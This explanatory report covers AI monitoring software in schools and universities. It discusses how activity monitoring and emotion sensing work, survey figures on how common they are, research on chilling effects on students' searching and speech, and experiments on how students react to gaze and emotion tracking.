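# AI monitoring of students: its effects on behaviour and wellbeing, and its ethics

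## How does AI monitoring of students work, and how common is it?

AI monitoring software automatically collects and classifies data on what students do, write, look at or feel, and may alert an adult. Schools buy it mainly to find children at risk of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, while universities use it mainly to supervise exams that students sit at home. Supporters hope it will help children whose troubles no adult had noticed. Critics object to the constant surveillance of young people who have little say in it, and point out that hardly any independent research has tested whether the products work.

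Most figures on AI monitoring of students come from American K-12 schools (roughly ages 5 to 18). The first products there collected only public social media posts from the area around a school, according to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), a study of the companies that sell monitoring. Schoolwork has since moved onto school accounts and laptops, which gives software far more to scan. K-12 Dive reports that 88 percent of American school districts had a one-device-per-student policy in their high schools in 2026, whereas about 66 percent of high school students had such a programme in 2020.

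A monitoring system links a search or sentence to a named student and alerts someone, whereas a web filter blocks pages. American schools have used filters for much longer, and a federal law, the Children's Internet Protection Act, requires them.

### The main kinds of monitoring

Student activity monitoring is the most common and most researched kind of AI monitoring in schools. It tracks students' searches, screens, documents and messages on school devices or accounts. Claire Bryan, a Seattle Times reporter who investigated its use in Vancouver, Washington, told KNKX (2025) that the software is on every student device and covers whatever a student types, at school or at home. The Hechinger Report describes three pieces of student writing that set off alerts in that district, none of them addressed to the school: a search-engine question about a violent boyfriend, an email threatening suicide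 after a rejection, and an online diary in which a gay teenager wrote about homophobic parents.

Online proctoring uses a webcam, microphone and screen capture to supervise a remote exam, often with software that flags suspected cheating. The software may flag a second voice in the room or a long look away from the screen. Proctoring lasts only as long as the exam, and the student knows it is happening. It covers less time than activity monitoring but is much more intrusive while it runs, because the camera points into a bedroom or kitchen.

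Attention and emotion sensing software uses gaze, face, posture or body signals to estimate whether a student is attentive, confused, bored or upset. This requires inference that activity monitoring can often do without, because evidence such as a threat in an email is explicit. Press reports in 2018 described one attention and emotion sensing system at a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, where classroom cameras scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds.

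Schools also track students' movements around the building using facial recognition cameras, the location of phones and laptops, and digital hall passes, which record when a student left a classroom and for how long. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026), lists hall passes and the tracking of eye and body movements among the products that districts now buy specifically to monitor behaviour.

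Prediction programs use records the school already holds, such as grades, attendance and discipline, to calculate how likely a student is to drop out or, in some districts, to commit a crime or an act of violence. A student can therefore attract attention without having done anything in particular that day. The two approaches have begun to merge. Four of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and her colleagues examined turn online activity into a "wellness" or "risk" score for each student.

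### From a message to a phone call

*Suicide Risk Identified Through Online Activity in Top 50 School District*, a case study published by the monitoring company Lightspeed Systems, shows the typical stages of an alert. Late at night, a student in a large American district typed a despairing message into an online document on a district laptop, then ran a search related to suicide. The software flagged both. Within minutes, a company employee on the night shift read them and passed them to the district's safety team, and the local school police became involved. This is the vendor's own success story, so it doesn't show how such cases usually end.

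Monitoring starts with collecting data. Of the 14 companies, seven get their data through the accounts that schools give to students, four through software on the device, three through a browser extension and three through a direct link between the company's computers and the school's online services; several combine these. Monitoring through an account can reach any device on which the student logs in. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, the public information page of one of the best-known vendors, says the company does not monitor personal devices. *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal analysis of Gaggle's service, points out that a student who opens a school account on a family computer exposes that computer's screen to monitoring. Both statements can be true, because the company scans the account on whatever device it is open. Gaggle contradicts itself about web browsing, denying in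 one answer that it monitors browsers and stating in another that it covers activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome.

Next the software classifies what it has captured. The oldest method is a list of words. Gaggle's list, according to *Beyond the Classroom*, contains profanity and references to self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs. Word lists are cheap and predictable, but they cannot distinguish a threat from a book report. Other systems use a language model trained on many examples of worrying and harmless text, from which it learns the combinations of words that tend to go with each. The model gives each new message a score, and the system flags the message if the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. In *Suicide Prevention*, Lightspeed Systems says its machine learning separates students at risk from students writing an essay on *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A language model can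 use context that a word list ignores, but lowering the threshold to catch more students in danger also flags more students who were joking.

Some companies then have staff review what the software flags before it reaches the school. At Gaggle, a first reviewer reads the flagged item with the surrounding text and discards it if it looks harmless. Anything that seems to show a threat, a mental health problem or possible harm goes to a second reviewer, who decides how serious and urgent it is. Companies without a review team send flagged items straight to school staff.

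Gaggle (2023) lists three outcomes for web searches: no action if the search is for schoolwork, an email to the district's emergency contacts if the content is questionable, and an immediate phone call if a student may be in danger. The contact may be a principal, a counsellor or a superintendent. If three attempts to reach the contacts fail and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to make a welfare check.

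The school then decides how to respond. Staff may talk to the student, call the parents, or do nothing. Some districts or systems also send alerts to parents or outside parties, according to Student Privacy Compass's guide to self-harm monitoring. But researchers from RAND, an American policy institute, wrote in Time that many schools automatically send suicide-risk alerts to local police on weekends and holidays, because no staff are available to read them.

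Gaggle deletes material it judges harmless after 30 days, but keeps records of incidents until the student leaves, the contract ends or the district asks for deletion. Stored files can be exposed by mistake, as happened when reporters asked the Vancouver district for information about its monitoring and were given access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, according to Fortune (2025). New West Record reports that the files had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them.

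### Flags, false alarms and base rates

A flag is an alert the software raises when it classifies something a student did as a possible problem. A false alarm is a flag on a student who posed no danger, was in no danger or broke no rule. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025).

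How many false alarms a system produces depends on its accuracy and on the base rate, the share of students who have the problem the software looks for. Suppose that in a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 50 are in serious danger, a base rate of 0.5 percent. The software flags 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,950, or 199 students. Of the 244 students flagged, about four in five are false alarms. If 500 students were in danger and the software had the same error rates, about 70 percent of the flags would be correct. Planned violence and suicide attempts are rare, so even good software produces mostly false alarms when it looks for them.

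Vendors' percentages need similar care. Gaggle states that about 0.0036 percent of cases are worrying enough to be reported to an adult, and that its volume was about 10 billion items in one school year. If the percentage applies to that volume, there were around 360,000 incidents. The company says about 0.41 percent of incidents lead to police welfare checks, which would be nearly 1,500 visits. The first percentage is tiny because its denominator includes every email, document and calendar entry, and a single student produces thousands of those.

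### What changes when software does the watching

Teachers have always monitored students, but a teacher walking between the desks sees one screen for a few seconds, usually knows whose it is and what the assignment was, and soon forgets most of it. Software scans every student's writing, including what they write late at night, without that personal familiarity. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises nine billion items scanned in the 2025–26 school year, a scale that would be hard to reach any other way. About 1,500 districts used the company's service in early 2025, according to New West Record. Scholars call this continuous automated collection and analysis of digital traces dataveillance.

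Teachers usually become suspicious because of something about a particular child, whereas monitoring software scans every student's activity and flags some of it as suspicious. The first person to read a student's private sentence may be a stranger at a company in another state. A passing remark that a teacher might have answered with just a look is recorded in a file with a date. But the software can also pick up signs of distress that teachers would miss, because it runs at midnight and a student who hides distress in class may still type about it.

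Monitoring also affects some students more than others. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that students who have only a school device, often those from poorer families, do more of their private searching and writing where the software can scan it. Classmates with their own phone and laptop can keep their private activity off the school device.

### What the companies offer

The fullest survey of the industry, by O'Daffer and colleagues, appeared in July 2025. They searched a database of American public purchasing records and an index of educational products, found 169 candidate companies, and kept the 14 that monitor students' communications, social media or browsing and link the results to named individuals. Two coders then reviewed each company's website.

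Twelve of the 14 companies offer monitoring around the clock, wherever the student is. Thirteen cover school-issued devices. Some also cover at least some activity on students' own computers and phones (five companies) or personal accounts (six). All 14 flag students automatically. Ten state that they use AI to do it, and the other four do not explain their method. Only six describe a team of people who review flags before the school receives them. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, state that they contact the police themselves when they think it necessary.

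These numbers come from what company websites stated between February and June 2024. Because the websites are advertisements, they may promote features that few schools switch on and leave out others. One company, Sergeant Laboratories, published almost nothing and declined to answer questions. The coding is also doubtful in at least one place. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies with no human review, but Gaggle's own pages advertise two rounds of it. The study is best read as a catalogue of what schools can buy. Finding out how many schools buy these products, and which settings they choose, requires a different kind of evidence.

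### How many schools do it

The most widely cited prevalence figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights. Its report on the 2024–25 school year, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), draws on online surveys of 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, and of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, all conducted between June and August 2025. In these surveys, 89 percent of teachers said that their school monitors students' online activity, as did 87 percent of students but only half of parents. The teachers' figure has barely changed since 2021–22, which suggests that the American market became saturated some years ago.

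Of the 716 teachers at monitoring schools, 90 percent said monitoring covers school-issued devices and 29 percent said it covers students' personal devices. Half said it runs only during school hours, and 39 percent said it continues outside them. Among all the teachers surveyed, roughly one in four reported monitoring on personal devices and one in three reported it after hours. Hurkadli and Stewart cite another survey in which 42 percent reported that monitoring continues off campus.

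These after-hours figures are much lower than the share of companies that offer round-the-clock service, which is 12 out of 14. Some schools may switch the night-time function off, and some teachers may not know it is on, since alerts at night go to only a few designated contacts.

Another limit of the 89 percent figure is that it can include monitoring without AI. Laird and colleagues defined activity monitoring for their respondents as any technology that tracks students online, including a log of when a student signs in or a teacher's live view of the class's screens, neither of which needs AI. CoSN, the professional association for school technology leaders, asked about AI directly in a newer survey, reported in *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). Of the 607 technology leaders in American school systems surveyed between January and March 2026, 38 percent said that their district uses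 AI tools to monitor student safety.

| Practice | Laird and colleagues: teachers, 2024–25 | CoSN: district technology leaders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online activity monitoring, with or without AI | 89% | – |
| AI tools for student-safety monitoring | – | 38% |
| Cameras that use AI | – | 41% |
| Facial recognition | 33% | 9% |
| AI behaviour analysis | – | 8% |
| Location tracking by phone, laptop or hall pass | 34% | – |
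| Predicting dropout or readiness for college | 61% | – |
| Predicting crime or violence | 20% | – |

The facial recognition figures are hard to reconcile. Part of the difference may come from how the surveys count, because a large district gives one answer in CoSN's survey but employs thousands of the teachers whom CDT might sample. The CDT question also mentioned cameras that detect irregular movements, so a teacher who knew only that the school had some kind of smart camera might well have said yes. The technology leaders in CoSN's survey are more likely than teachers to know what their systems do, so their figure is probably the better measure of what is installed. They are not impartial, though, and Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring products, was a partner in the survey.

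It is clearer that AI monitoring is growing than how common it is. The share of districts with AI cameras rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 41 percent in 2026, while the share with facial recognition rose only from 8 to 9 percent. CoSN first asked about AI safety monitoring in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

American rates are a poor guide to other countries, where the law and the market differ. In its statutory safeguarding guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, England's Department for Education expects every school to have monitoring as well as filtering, whereas American schools that monitor have mostly just chosen to buy a product. But the English expectation doesn't show how many schools use AI, because the department also accepts monitoring by staff who walk round the room and look at the screens.

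## Do students say and search less when they know they are monitored?

Many American students say they do. In 2022, about half of the high school students who knew of monitoring at their school told CDT that they keep their true thoughts to themselves online because of it, and almost eight in ten said they search more carefully. Experiments, mostly with adults, show more modest effects. People become slightly less comfortable speaking and searching online when researchers remind them that someone is collecting their data.

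Researchers say monitoring has a chilling effect when people hold back from lawful speech, searching or disclosure because they fear the consequences of being observed. This definition excludes stopping a student from emailing a threat, which is what the school intended monitoring to do. It includes deterring a student from looking up the symptoms of depression, which is a loss for the student with no benefit to the school.

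### From noticing to holding back

Most recent research uses a causal theory from *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022). As Daoust Braun (2026) describes it, something makes a person notice data collection in everyday life, and they feel watched. Feeling watched leads them to expect bad but uncertain consequences from legitimate communication, so they hold back. At school, this might begin when a classmate is called to the office over a private message. Other students realise that the software scans messages, imagine their own being read out to a parent, and stop writing about certain things.

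Most students know that their school monitors them, but they may not be thinking about it as they type, and a student who has forgotten the software has no reason to hold back. CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022) found that fewer than half of the students who had signed a form for their school device remembered anything in it about online tracking. But a student who wrongly believes that a teacher reads every document may write very cautiously even if the school reads none. Scholars often compare this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking.

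There is less agreement about why people hold back. The simplest explanation, and the original one in debates about free speech, is that they fear punishment. If that is right, people with the most to fear will hold back most, and a credible promise not to punish them would make them candid again.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney argues that chilling effects come from conformity: people who feel observed move towards what the powerful or the majority approve of, even if nobody threatens them. If he is right, students would censor themselves even if their school promised never to discipline anyone for what the monitoring software flags. A boy who is unsure of his sexuality, for example, may not want the counsellor to know.

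*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, summarises an older explanation that the psychologists White and Zimbardo offered in 1975. People like to stand out among supporters but prefer anonymity when they feel threatened. Surveillance singles them out, so under threat they try to become inconspicuous again by saying less, a response called deindividuation. White and Zimbardo also drew on reactance, the urge to take back a threatened freedom, which can have the opposite effect, since a defiant student may say more. Something similar may have happened in Hong Kong after its national security law took effect. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people there twice and found that opponents of the government feared the law more, guarded their privacy more carefully and were more politically active on Facebook.

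Which of these explanations is true can vary from person to person, and from day to day for the same person. Researchers have tested whether people hold back much more than they have tested why.

### The Swiss experiment

The strongest test so far is by Festic and colleagues (2026). They recruited a representative sample of internet users aged 16 and over in German-speaking Switzerland, and analysed the 827 who answered at least 12 of 19 prompts over six weeks in autumn 2023. Each prompt was a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of seeing a version that drew attention to data collection. Otherwise they saw a control version on the same subject that did not mention it. On abortion, for example, the control article covered a new ban in some American states, while the other described women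 deleting period-tracking apps because they worried about how the data might be used. Participants thought the study was about news consumption.

After reading, they answered questions that measured three kinds of holding back:

- **Sharing opinions.** How comfortable would they feel giving their opinion on the subject online, from 1 to 5?
- **Searching.** Would they feel comfortable searching for sensitive information on the subject? Those who said yes had to do it and paste in a link.
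- **Disclosing.** Would they answer a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination, or would they decline because they felt uncomfortable?

Two of the three involved doing something, which makes them better evidence than a question about feelings. Each person also saw both versions at different times, so the researchers could compare people with themselves, and differences in personality or upbringing can't explain the result.

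People reminded of data collection were less comfortable sharing opinions, searching and disclosing information. Their comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower, and the odds ratios for feeling comfortable were 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing. If someone would normally be comfortable on 70 percent of occasions, a ratio of 0.87 would lower that to about 67 percent, and 0.77 to about 64 percent.

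These effects are small. The drop in comfort with sharing opinions is about half the gap between women and men in the same study, which was 0.36 points. Comfort with sharing also rose by around 0.23 points between the first prompt and the last, whichever version people read, so getting used to the exercise changed the answers more than a reminder did. Festic and colleagues estimate that individual effects ranged from a drop of about half a point to a rise of 0.17, so some people may have become slightly more willing to speak.

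People who saw more reminders overall were less comfortable searching than people who saw fewer, but the differences for opinions and disclosure were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because everyone had the same 70 percent chance of a reminder at each prompt. Most participants therefore saw a similar number, which left little variation to compare, and nobody went through the six weeks without any.

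The reminders were supposed to work by making people feel watched, but they raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a quarter of the drop in comfort with sharing opinions. Participants already scored about 3.7, so there may have been little room for the feeling to increase. But the articles with reminders also told people what could go wrong with a particular kind of data, and perhaps this concrete consequence caused most of the reminders' effect. If so, a student who hears what happened to a classmate would hold back more than one who reads a general notice about monitoring. The experiment was not designed to separate the effect of learning about a consequence from the effect of feeling watched.

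### Would the same happen in a school?

The participants in the Swiss experiment were 47 years old on average, and they read news about surveillance rather than being monitored by a school. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists but provides little evidence of how strong it is in teenagers whose schools monitor their laptops.

There are good reasons to expect a stronger effect at school. The Swiss participants had to worry about distant companies and governments that were unlikely to single them out, whereas a student knows who might read the flag and that this person can call their parents. Some participants also said in follow-up discussions that they hold back more in everyday life than they did in the study, because they trusted the university that ran it. Festic and colleagues think this means their study underestimated the effect. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the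 33 people in these discussions had just heard about the research and seen their own results.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. Students who have had monitoring software on every school device since they were ten may have stopped noticing it. CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021) found that about seven in ten parents and teachers at schools with monitoring thought its benefits outweighed concerns about privacy, compared with about four in ten of those whose school had none or who did not know whether it did. People may come to accept monitoring as they get used to it, although schools may also buy it where parents and teachers already like the idea.

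Evidence on age is mixed. Penney reported in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) that younger people in his survey were more likely to be chilled in every scenario, most of all by government surveillance. The Swiss team found no sign that reminders affected younger and older people's comfort with sharing opinions differently. For searching and disclosing, their statistical models produced no usable answer. The Swiss result on comfort deserves more weight than Penney's because his participants were predicting their reactions to imaginary situations. Neither study was about children.

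Nationality may matter too. In a study of digital advertising, Strycharz and Segijn found that chilling effects were more common among Americans than among the Dutch, according to a summary by Festic and colleagues. A Swiss figure therefore may not apply to American schools, where most monitoring research takes place.

### What people actually look up

Experiments like the Swiss one are recent. The evidence that first persuaded many researchers came from studies of online behaviour before and after June 2013, when the press revealed the extent of online surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects before and after the news, covering more than 81 million page views, and found a significant fall. Marthews and Tucker made a similar comparison of Google searches in 41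 countries. Searches fell for terms that might interest a government and also for personal terms, which are closer to what a teenager would want to hide from a school.

These studies measured what people actually looked up, so they did not rely on memory or self-reports. Their weakness is that other things also changed in the summer of 2013, and researchers could not randomly assign who heard the news.

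An Austrian study, Stubenvoll and Binder's *Is knowledge power?* (2024), points the other way. It used browser histories to test whether learning about data collection makes people hold back. Its 500 participants were students, most of them women, and closer in age to school pupils than the Swiss sample. Some learned facts about data collection and others learned how to protect themselves. Neither lesson had a significant effect on behaviour, and the students who learned facts held back less over time.

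The two experiments do not flatly contradict each other. A lesson explains how tracking works and may even reassure people who had imagined something worse, whereas a story about women deleting their health apps is a warning. The Austrian study also compared different people with each other, and with 500 participants, such a comparison could easily miss an effect as small as the Swiss one. But the study gives no support to the idea that an honest explanation silences people, which weakens the case for a school telling students as little as possible about its software to avoid chilling them.

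People also seem to respond differently to being monitored than to having content blocked. Stoycheff showed 540 Americans a notice about either data collection or content moderation. Festic and colleagues report that both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the one about data collection made people hold back. If the same is true in schools, the web filters that students have complained about for decades are a poor guide to the effects of monitoring.

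None of these researchers recorded what school pupils typed before and after monitoring began. Penney's method would suit the question well, because districts switched their software on at different times. A researcher could compare searches for topics such as depression or contraception in districts that had just told students about monitoring and in districts that had not yet told them. Older web filters, where they kept logs, might supply figures from before monitoring began. The researcher could not tell from the logs whether students had moved the missing searches to their phones.

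### What students say about themselves

The most direct evidence from students is in CDT's surveys. In June 2021, CDT surveyed 420 American students in grades 9 to 12. Of those who said their school used monitoring software, six in ten agreed that they "do not share my true thoughts or ideas" because they know they are being monitored online. Eighty percent agreed that they are more careful about what they search for. A year later, CDT put nearly the same statements to 348 students at schools with monitoring, and 48 percent agreed with the first and 78 percent with the second.

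| Survey | Do not share true thoughts | Search more carefully | Comfortable with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58% | 80% | 50% |
| 2022 | 48% | 78% | 63% |
| 2023 | – | – | 52% |
| 2024 | – | – | 49% |
| 2025 | – | – | 57% |

The ten-point fall in the first column may partly reflect a change in wording. The 2021 statement referred to activity that "is being monitored", while the 2022 version, which Education Week (2022) quotes, used "may be monitored". Students who would hold back if they knew they were being monitored might not do so if monitoring were only possible. With 348 respondents, the 2022 figure could also be off by about five points in either direction.

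CDT has kept surveying students every year, but its reports from 2023 to 2025 give no figures for self-censorship. The numbers that people still quote are therefore more than four years old, and come from before most students had used an AI chatbot. The later reports do track how comfortable students are with monitoring. CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023) recorded a sharp drop in comfort, CDT (2024) a further small one, and Laird and colleagues a partial recovery to 57 percent in 2025. That recovery does not show that students have become more candid again. In the 2022 survey, when comfort was at its highest, almost half of students at monitored schools said they were hiding their true thoughts. Students can be comfortable with monitoring because they never write anything that matters to them on a school account.

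The 48 and 78 percent figures may not show how much monitoring itself changes behaviour, because the survey statements named monitoring as the reason for holding back and students could only agree or disagree. A student who keeps quiet online mainly because classmates take screenshots might well agree. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and CDT had no comparison group of students without monitoring. Self-reports can also differ widely from experimental results. In a Swiss survey by Latzer, Festic and Kappeler, between 20 and 45 percent of 1,202 internet users said that they held back from various online activities because of surveillance, but in a later experiment in Switzerland, reminders shifted behaviour by a few percentage points. The two results are not directly comparable, because the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder on people who already live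 with tracking. Still, 78 percent of students saying that they search more carefully does not mean that searches on sensitive subjects fell by anything like 78 percent.

The differences between groups are more informative than the totals, since a tendency to agree with statements should affect most groups alike. CDT found that 60 percent of students with learning differences said they do not share their true thoughts, compared with 45 percent of other students. Students whom the school had disciplined also reported more self-censorship, which fits the fear-of-punishment explanation, although students who get into trouble may differ in other ways. Boys reported self-censorship more often than girls, by 56 to 42 percent. For no obvious reason, the pattern was reversed in Switzerland, where women were less comfortable than men with sharing opinions.

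Some students avoid the monitoring instead of saying less. In the 2023 survey, 41 percent said they use workarounds to stop their school from monitoring them or blocking content. They then continue their conversations where the school cannot see them, which is harder for students who have only a school device.

### When is caution a loss?

A school administrator could welcome the 78 percent figure, since students should be as careful about what they search for on a school laptop as about what they shout in a corridor. Some of the searches that students now avoid will be for pornography, ways to cheat or a classmate's address, and the school wanted to deter those.

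Answers to CDT's question about searches could reflect either sensible restraint or a loss, because "more careful" covers both. Festic and colleagues see the same difficulty in their own work and call on future researchers to separate the two. Declining to give a website one's medical history, for example, may just be good judgement. Answers to the question about "true thoughts" are better evidence of loss, since few schools set out to stop students from having opinions, but some of the thoughts that students withhold will be insults.

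A useful test is whether the school would have wanted the student to go ahead. No school wants a student to abandon a history essay on terrorism because of the searches it requires, and hardly any would want a girl with a violent boyfriend to decide against searching for advice. In 2021, CDT suggested that monitoring might make students hesitate before looking for mental health resources. In the 2022 survey, two-thirds of teachers agreed that students who know about monitoring are less likely to visit websites that might help them, such as pages on how to come out to their family. This was the teachers' opinion, and they cannot see the searches that students decide not to make.

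Even an effect that looks trivial on a five-point scale could matter for searches like these across a school system. If 1,000 students a year in one large district would look up help for suicidal thoughts on a school device, and monitoring deterred 3 percent of them, roughly the drop in the Swiss example, 30 students would not search on that device. Some would use a phone instead, and a few might ask an adult. This example is hypothetical, and no one knows the real number.

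Self-censorship is also a problem for supporters of monitoring, because software that looks for distress depends on students typing candidly. The student in Vancouver, Washington, who searched for advice about her boyfriend set off an alert only because she typed the question. The better students understand the system, the fewer such things they will type, and those who keep quiet may include the ones with the most to hide from their families. But some students probably write things on a school account hoping that an adult will notice. Nobody knows how many students are in each group, and a vendor's count of alerts cannot settle the question because it leaves out the searches students decided not to make.

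In *The Surveilled Student* (2024), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that young people need intimate privacy because they are still working out who they are. She defines intimate privacy as people's control over who has access to their bodies, health, sexuality, innermost thoughts and close relationships, and to information about them. Young people try out beliefs they will later drop, ask embarrassing questions and confide in friends, and she argues that they cannot do so freely if the school may be reading. On this view, monitoring hinders students' development as well as deterring some searches, because they explore less.

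Only part of Citron's argument depends on the chilling effect. Her claim that monitoring stunts students would be hard to defend if they behaved exactly as before. But many people would still object to a stranger reading a teenager's questions about sex, even if the teenager never found out. The small effects in experiments therefore weaken her case without refuting it. Her claim about long-term development is the least tested part, because a six-week study using news articles cannot show how twelve years of monitoring affects a person.

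The best reply to critics of monitoring starts from the fact that children have never had as much privacy as adults. Parents look in drawers and teachers confiscate notes, and most people accept some of this because children can come to serious harm before they are able to judge the danger. Privacy is supposed to protect a student's chance to develop, but a student who dies by suicide at fifteen loses that chance entirely. Teenagers can also still explore ideas outside their school accounts, in a paper diary or in conversation with friends. Students are less hostile to monitoring than the critics are. In CDT's 2022 survey, only 29 percent of students agreed that it is unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide. Two-thirds were comfortable with monitoring to find students in a mental health crisis, and 78 percent with monitoring to prevent violence.

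This reply is a strong argument against the view that schools should never monitor anything, but a much weaker defence of the round-the-clock products that most companies sell. When CDT asked students about school-provided devices, 71 percent were comfortable with monitoring during school hours and only 30 percent with monitoring all the time. The purpose of monitoring mattered much less to students than its subject. While 65 percent were comfortable even with monitoring to catch cheating, only 22 percent were comfortable with a school using its software to find out whether a student is LGBTQ+. Students seem to draw the line roughly where Citron does, around evenings at home and the most private facts about themselves. The appeal to safety also assumes that monitoring prevents deaths, and if it doesn't, that appeal can't justify even a small loss of candour.

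## How do students react to AI that reads their attention and emotions?

University students mostly dislike the idea of AI that reads their attention and emotions. When researchers asked 132 Australian students to imagine a learning system that tracked their eyes or faces, the students expected to feel much more anxious and to learn less. There is far less evidence about students who use such systems.

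Students can respond to activity monitoring by choosing not to type a thought. They have less control over what a camera picks up, because attention and emotion sensing relies on eye movements and expressions that are often involuntary.

### From a camera image to a label

Researchers have tried pressure-sensitive chairs and wearable sensors, but cameras are cheaper and most student laptops already have one. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two main camera-based methods, which detect attention from students' gaze and emotion from their faces.

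Gaze-based attention detection software finds the student's face and eyes in each video frame. It uses the direction of the head and eyes to estimate where on the screen or in the room the student is looking. It then compares several seconds of these estimates with the pattern expected of someone doing the task. Eyes that move along lines of text suggest reading. If they stay on the window for longer than the developer's set limit, the software labels the student "distracted".

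Facial emotion detection also begins by finding the face. Some systems then measure the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, while many newer ones feed the whole image into a neural network trained on a large collection of labelled faces. The network gives a new face a score for each possible label, perhaps 0.6 for "confused", 0.3 for "bored" and 0.1 for "happy", and the system picks the highest. The teacher's dashboard may show only "confused", without the scores that indicate how uncertain the label is.

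The system can send its conclusion to the teacher, or send the student a hint or a message to get back to work.

### Can a camera tell who is lost?

A lecturer with 200 students can't see who has stopped following, and many students who are lost won't raise a hand. If software could identify them within a minute or two, the lecturer could explain the point again before moving on. Students see the attraction too. For *Who is Helping Whom?*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025) asked students to write stories about classrooms with AI observation. In some of the stories, shy students get help without asking, everyone receives equal attention, and an impartial record counters a teacher's favouritism.

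All of this depends on the system labelling students' attention and emotions correctly. A camera can measure roughly where a student is looking, but a student can stare at a page while thinking about lunch, or look at the ceiling while working out a proof. In one of the stories, the system labels a student as bored when he is tired from a late shift at work.

Emotions are harder still to infer. The labels on training images usually record what an observer thought the face showed, or which emotion an actor was trying to show. The network therefore learns to predict these labels, which may not match what the person felt. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary too much across cultures, situations and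 individuals to be reliable evidence of what someone feels. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) cite this review among the grounds for doubting emotion recognition.

Frequent measurement also produces more mistakes. The cameras in Hangzhou scanned faces every 30 seconds. Suppose software labels each of 30 pupils that often and is right 95 percent of the time. In a 45-minute lesson it would produce 2,700 labels, 135 of them wrong. Averaging the labels over several minutes would remove many random errors, but it would not help a student whose face the software misreads every time. An autistic participant in the Australian experiment expected to attract unnecessary attention because of unusual facial expressions and a lack of normal eye contact. Another participant said they looked angry when concentrating hard.

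Teachers misread faces too, so defenders of this software could fairly ask why it should meet a higher standard. One reason is that a teacher who thinks a student looks confused can ask the student, and usually knows whether that student always looks that way. More mistakes are acceptable in software that only prompts a teacher to ask than in software whose labels go into a student's record.

### The Australian experiment

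Han and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and showed each of them six short videos of a task in a learning system. In two videos, the system offered help, either by displaying a hint or by announcing that a teacher would come over, without any mention of how it knew that the student needed it. The other four videos showed the same two kinds of help, but participants learned that the system was observing the student, by tracking gaze in two videos and by reading facial emotion in the other two.

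After each video, participants rated twelve statements from 1 to 5. Six were about learning, such as whether the system would make it easier, and six were about feelings, such as anxiety and enjoyment. The researchers combined each set into a single score, where higher is better.

Disclosing the sensing lowered the score for feelings from 2.85 to 1.96 and the score for learning from 3.28 to 2.51. Anxiety rose from 3.03 to 4.22 and discomfort from 3.26 to 4.33. Before the disclosure, students tended to agree that the system would make learning easier (an average of 3.60), but afterwards they tended to disagree (2.56). Ratings changed significantly for every statement except the one that the system would help so much that students wouldn't really learn.

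Students disliked gaze tracking and emotion detection about equally. The score for feelings was 1.94 with gaze tracking and 1.97 with emotion detection, and none of the twelve statements showed a significant difference between the two. The researchers had expected students to mind gaze tracking less, because where someone looks seems less personal than what they feel. A university that replaced one with the other to reassure its students would probably gain little.

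The kind of help mattered much more:

| | Hint on the screen | Visit from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **Score for feelings (higher is better)** | | |
| Sensing not mentioned | 3.47 | 2.26 |
| Sensing disclosed | 2.21 | 1.70 |
| **Anxiety (higher is worse)** | | |
| Sensing not mentioned | 2.22 | 3.84 |
| Sensing disclosed | 3.93 | 4.50 |

A teacher's visit with no mention of sensing scored about as badly as a hint with sensing. Much of the students' dislike therefore seems to come from other people finding out that they are struggling. In written comments, 25 participants mentioned embarrassment or being judged by classmates, and one thought that teacher visits would lead to bullying. Others found it patronising for a computer to summon a teacher when an adult student could ask for help.

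This is a problem for supporters of sensing, who mainly argue that teachers could step in sooner. Students were more open to help they could control. One wanted the system to ask before showing a hint. Another suggested basing hints on how long the class usually takes over a task, which needs no camera. Han and colleagues recommend similar changes, including messaging the student privately before alerting the teacher, and using dashboards that show confusion across the whole class without naming anyone.

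The drop after disclosure is large, but the design may exaggerate it. Everyone saw the two videos without sensing first, so they had something better to compare the later videos with and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The Swiss researchers, who hid the purpose of their experiment from participants, found much smaller effects. But the prospect of a camera pointed at one's face is also more disturbing than a news article about data, so the design may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

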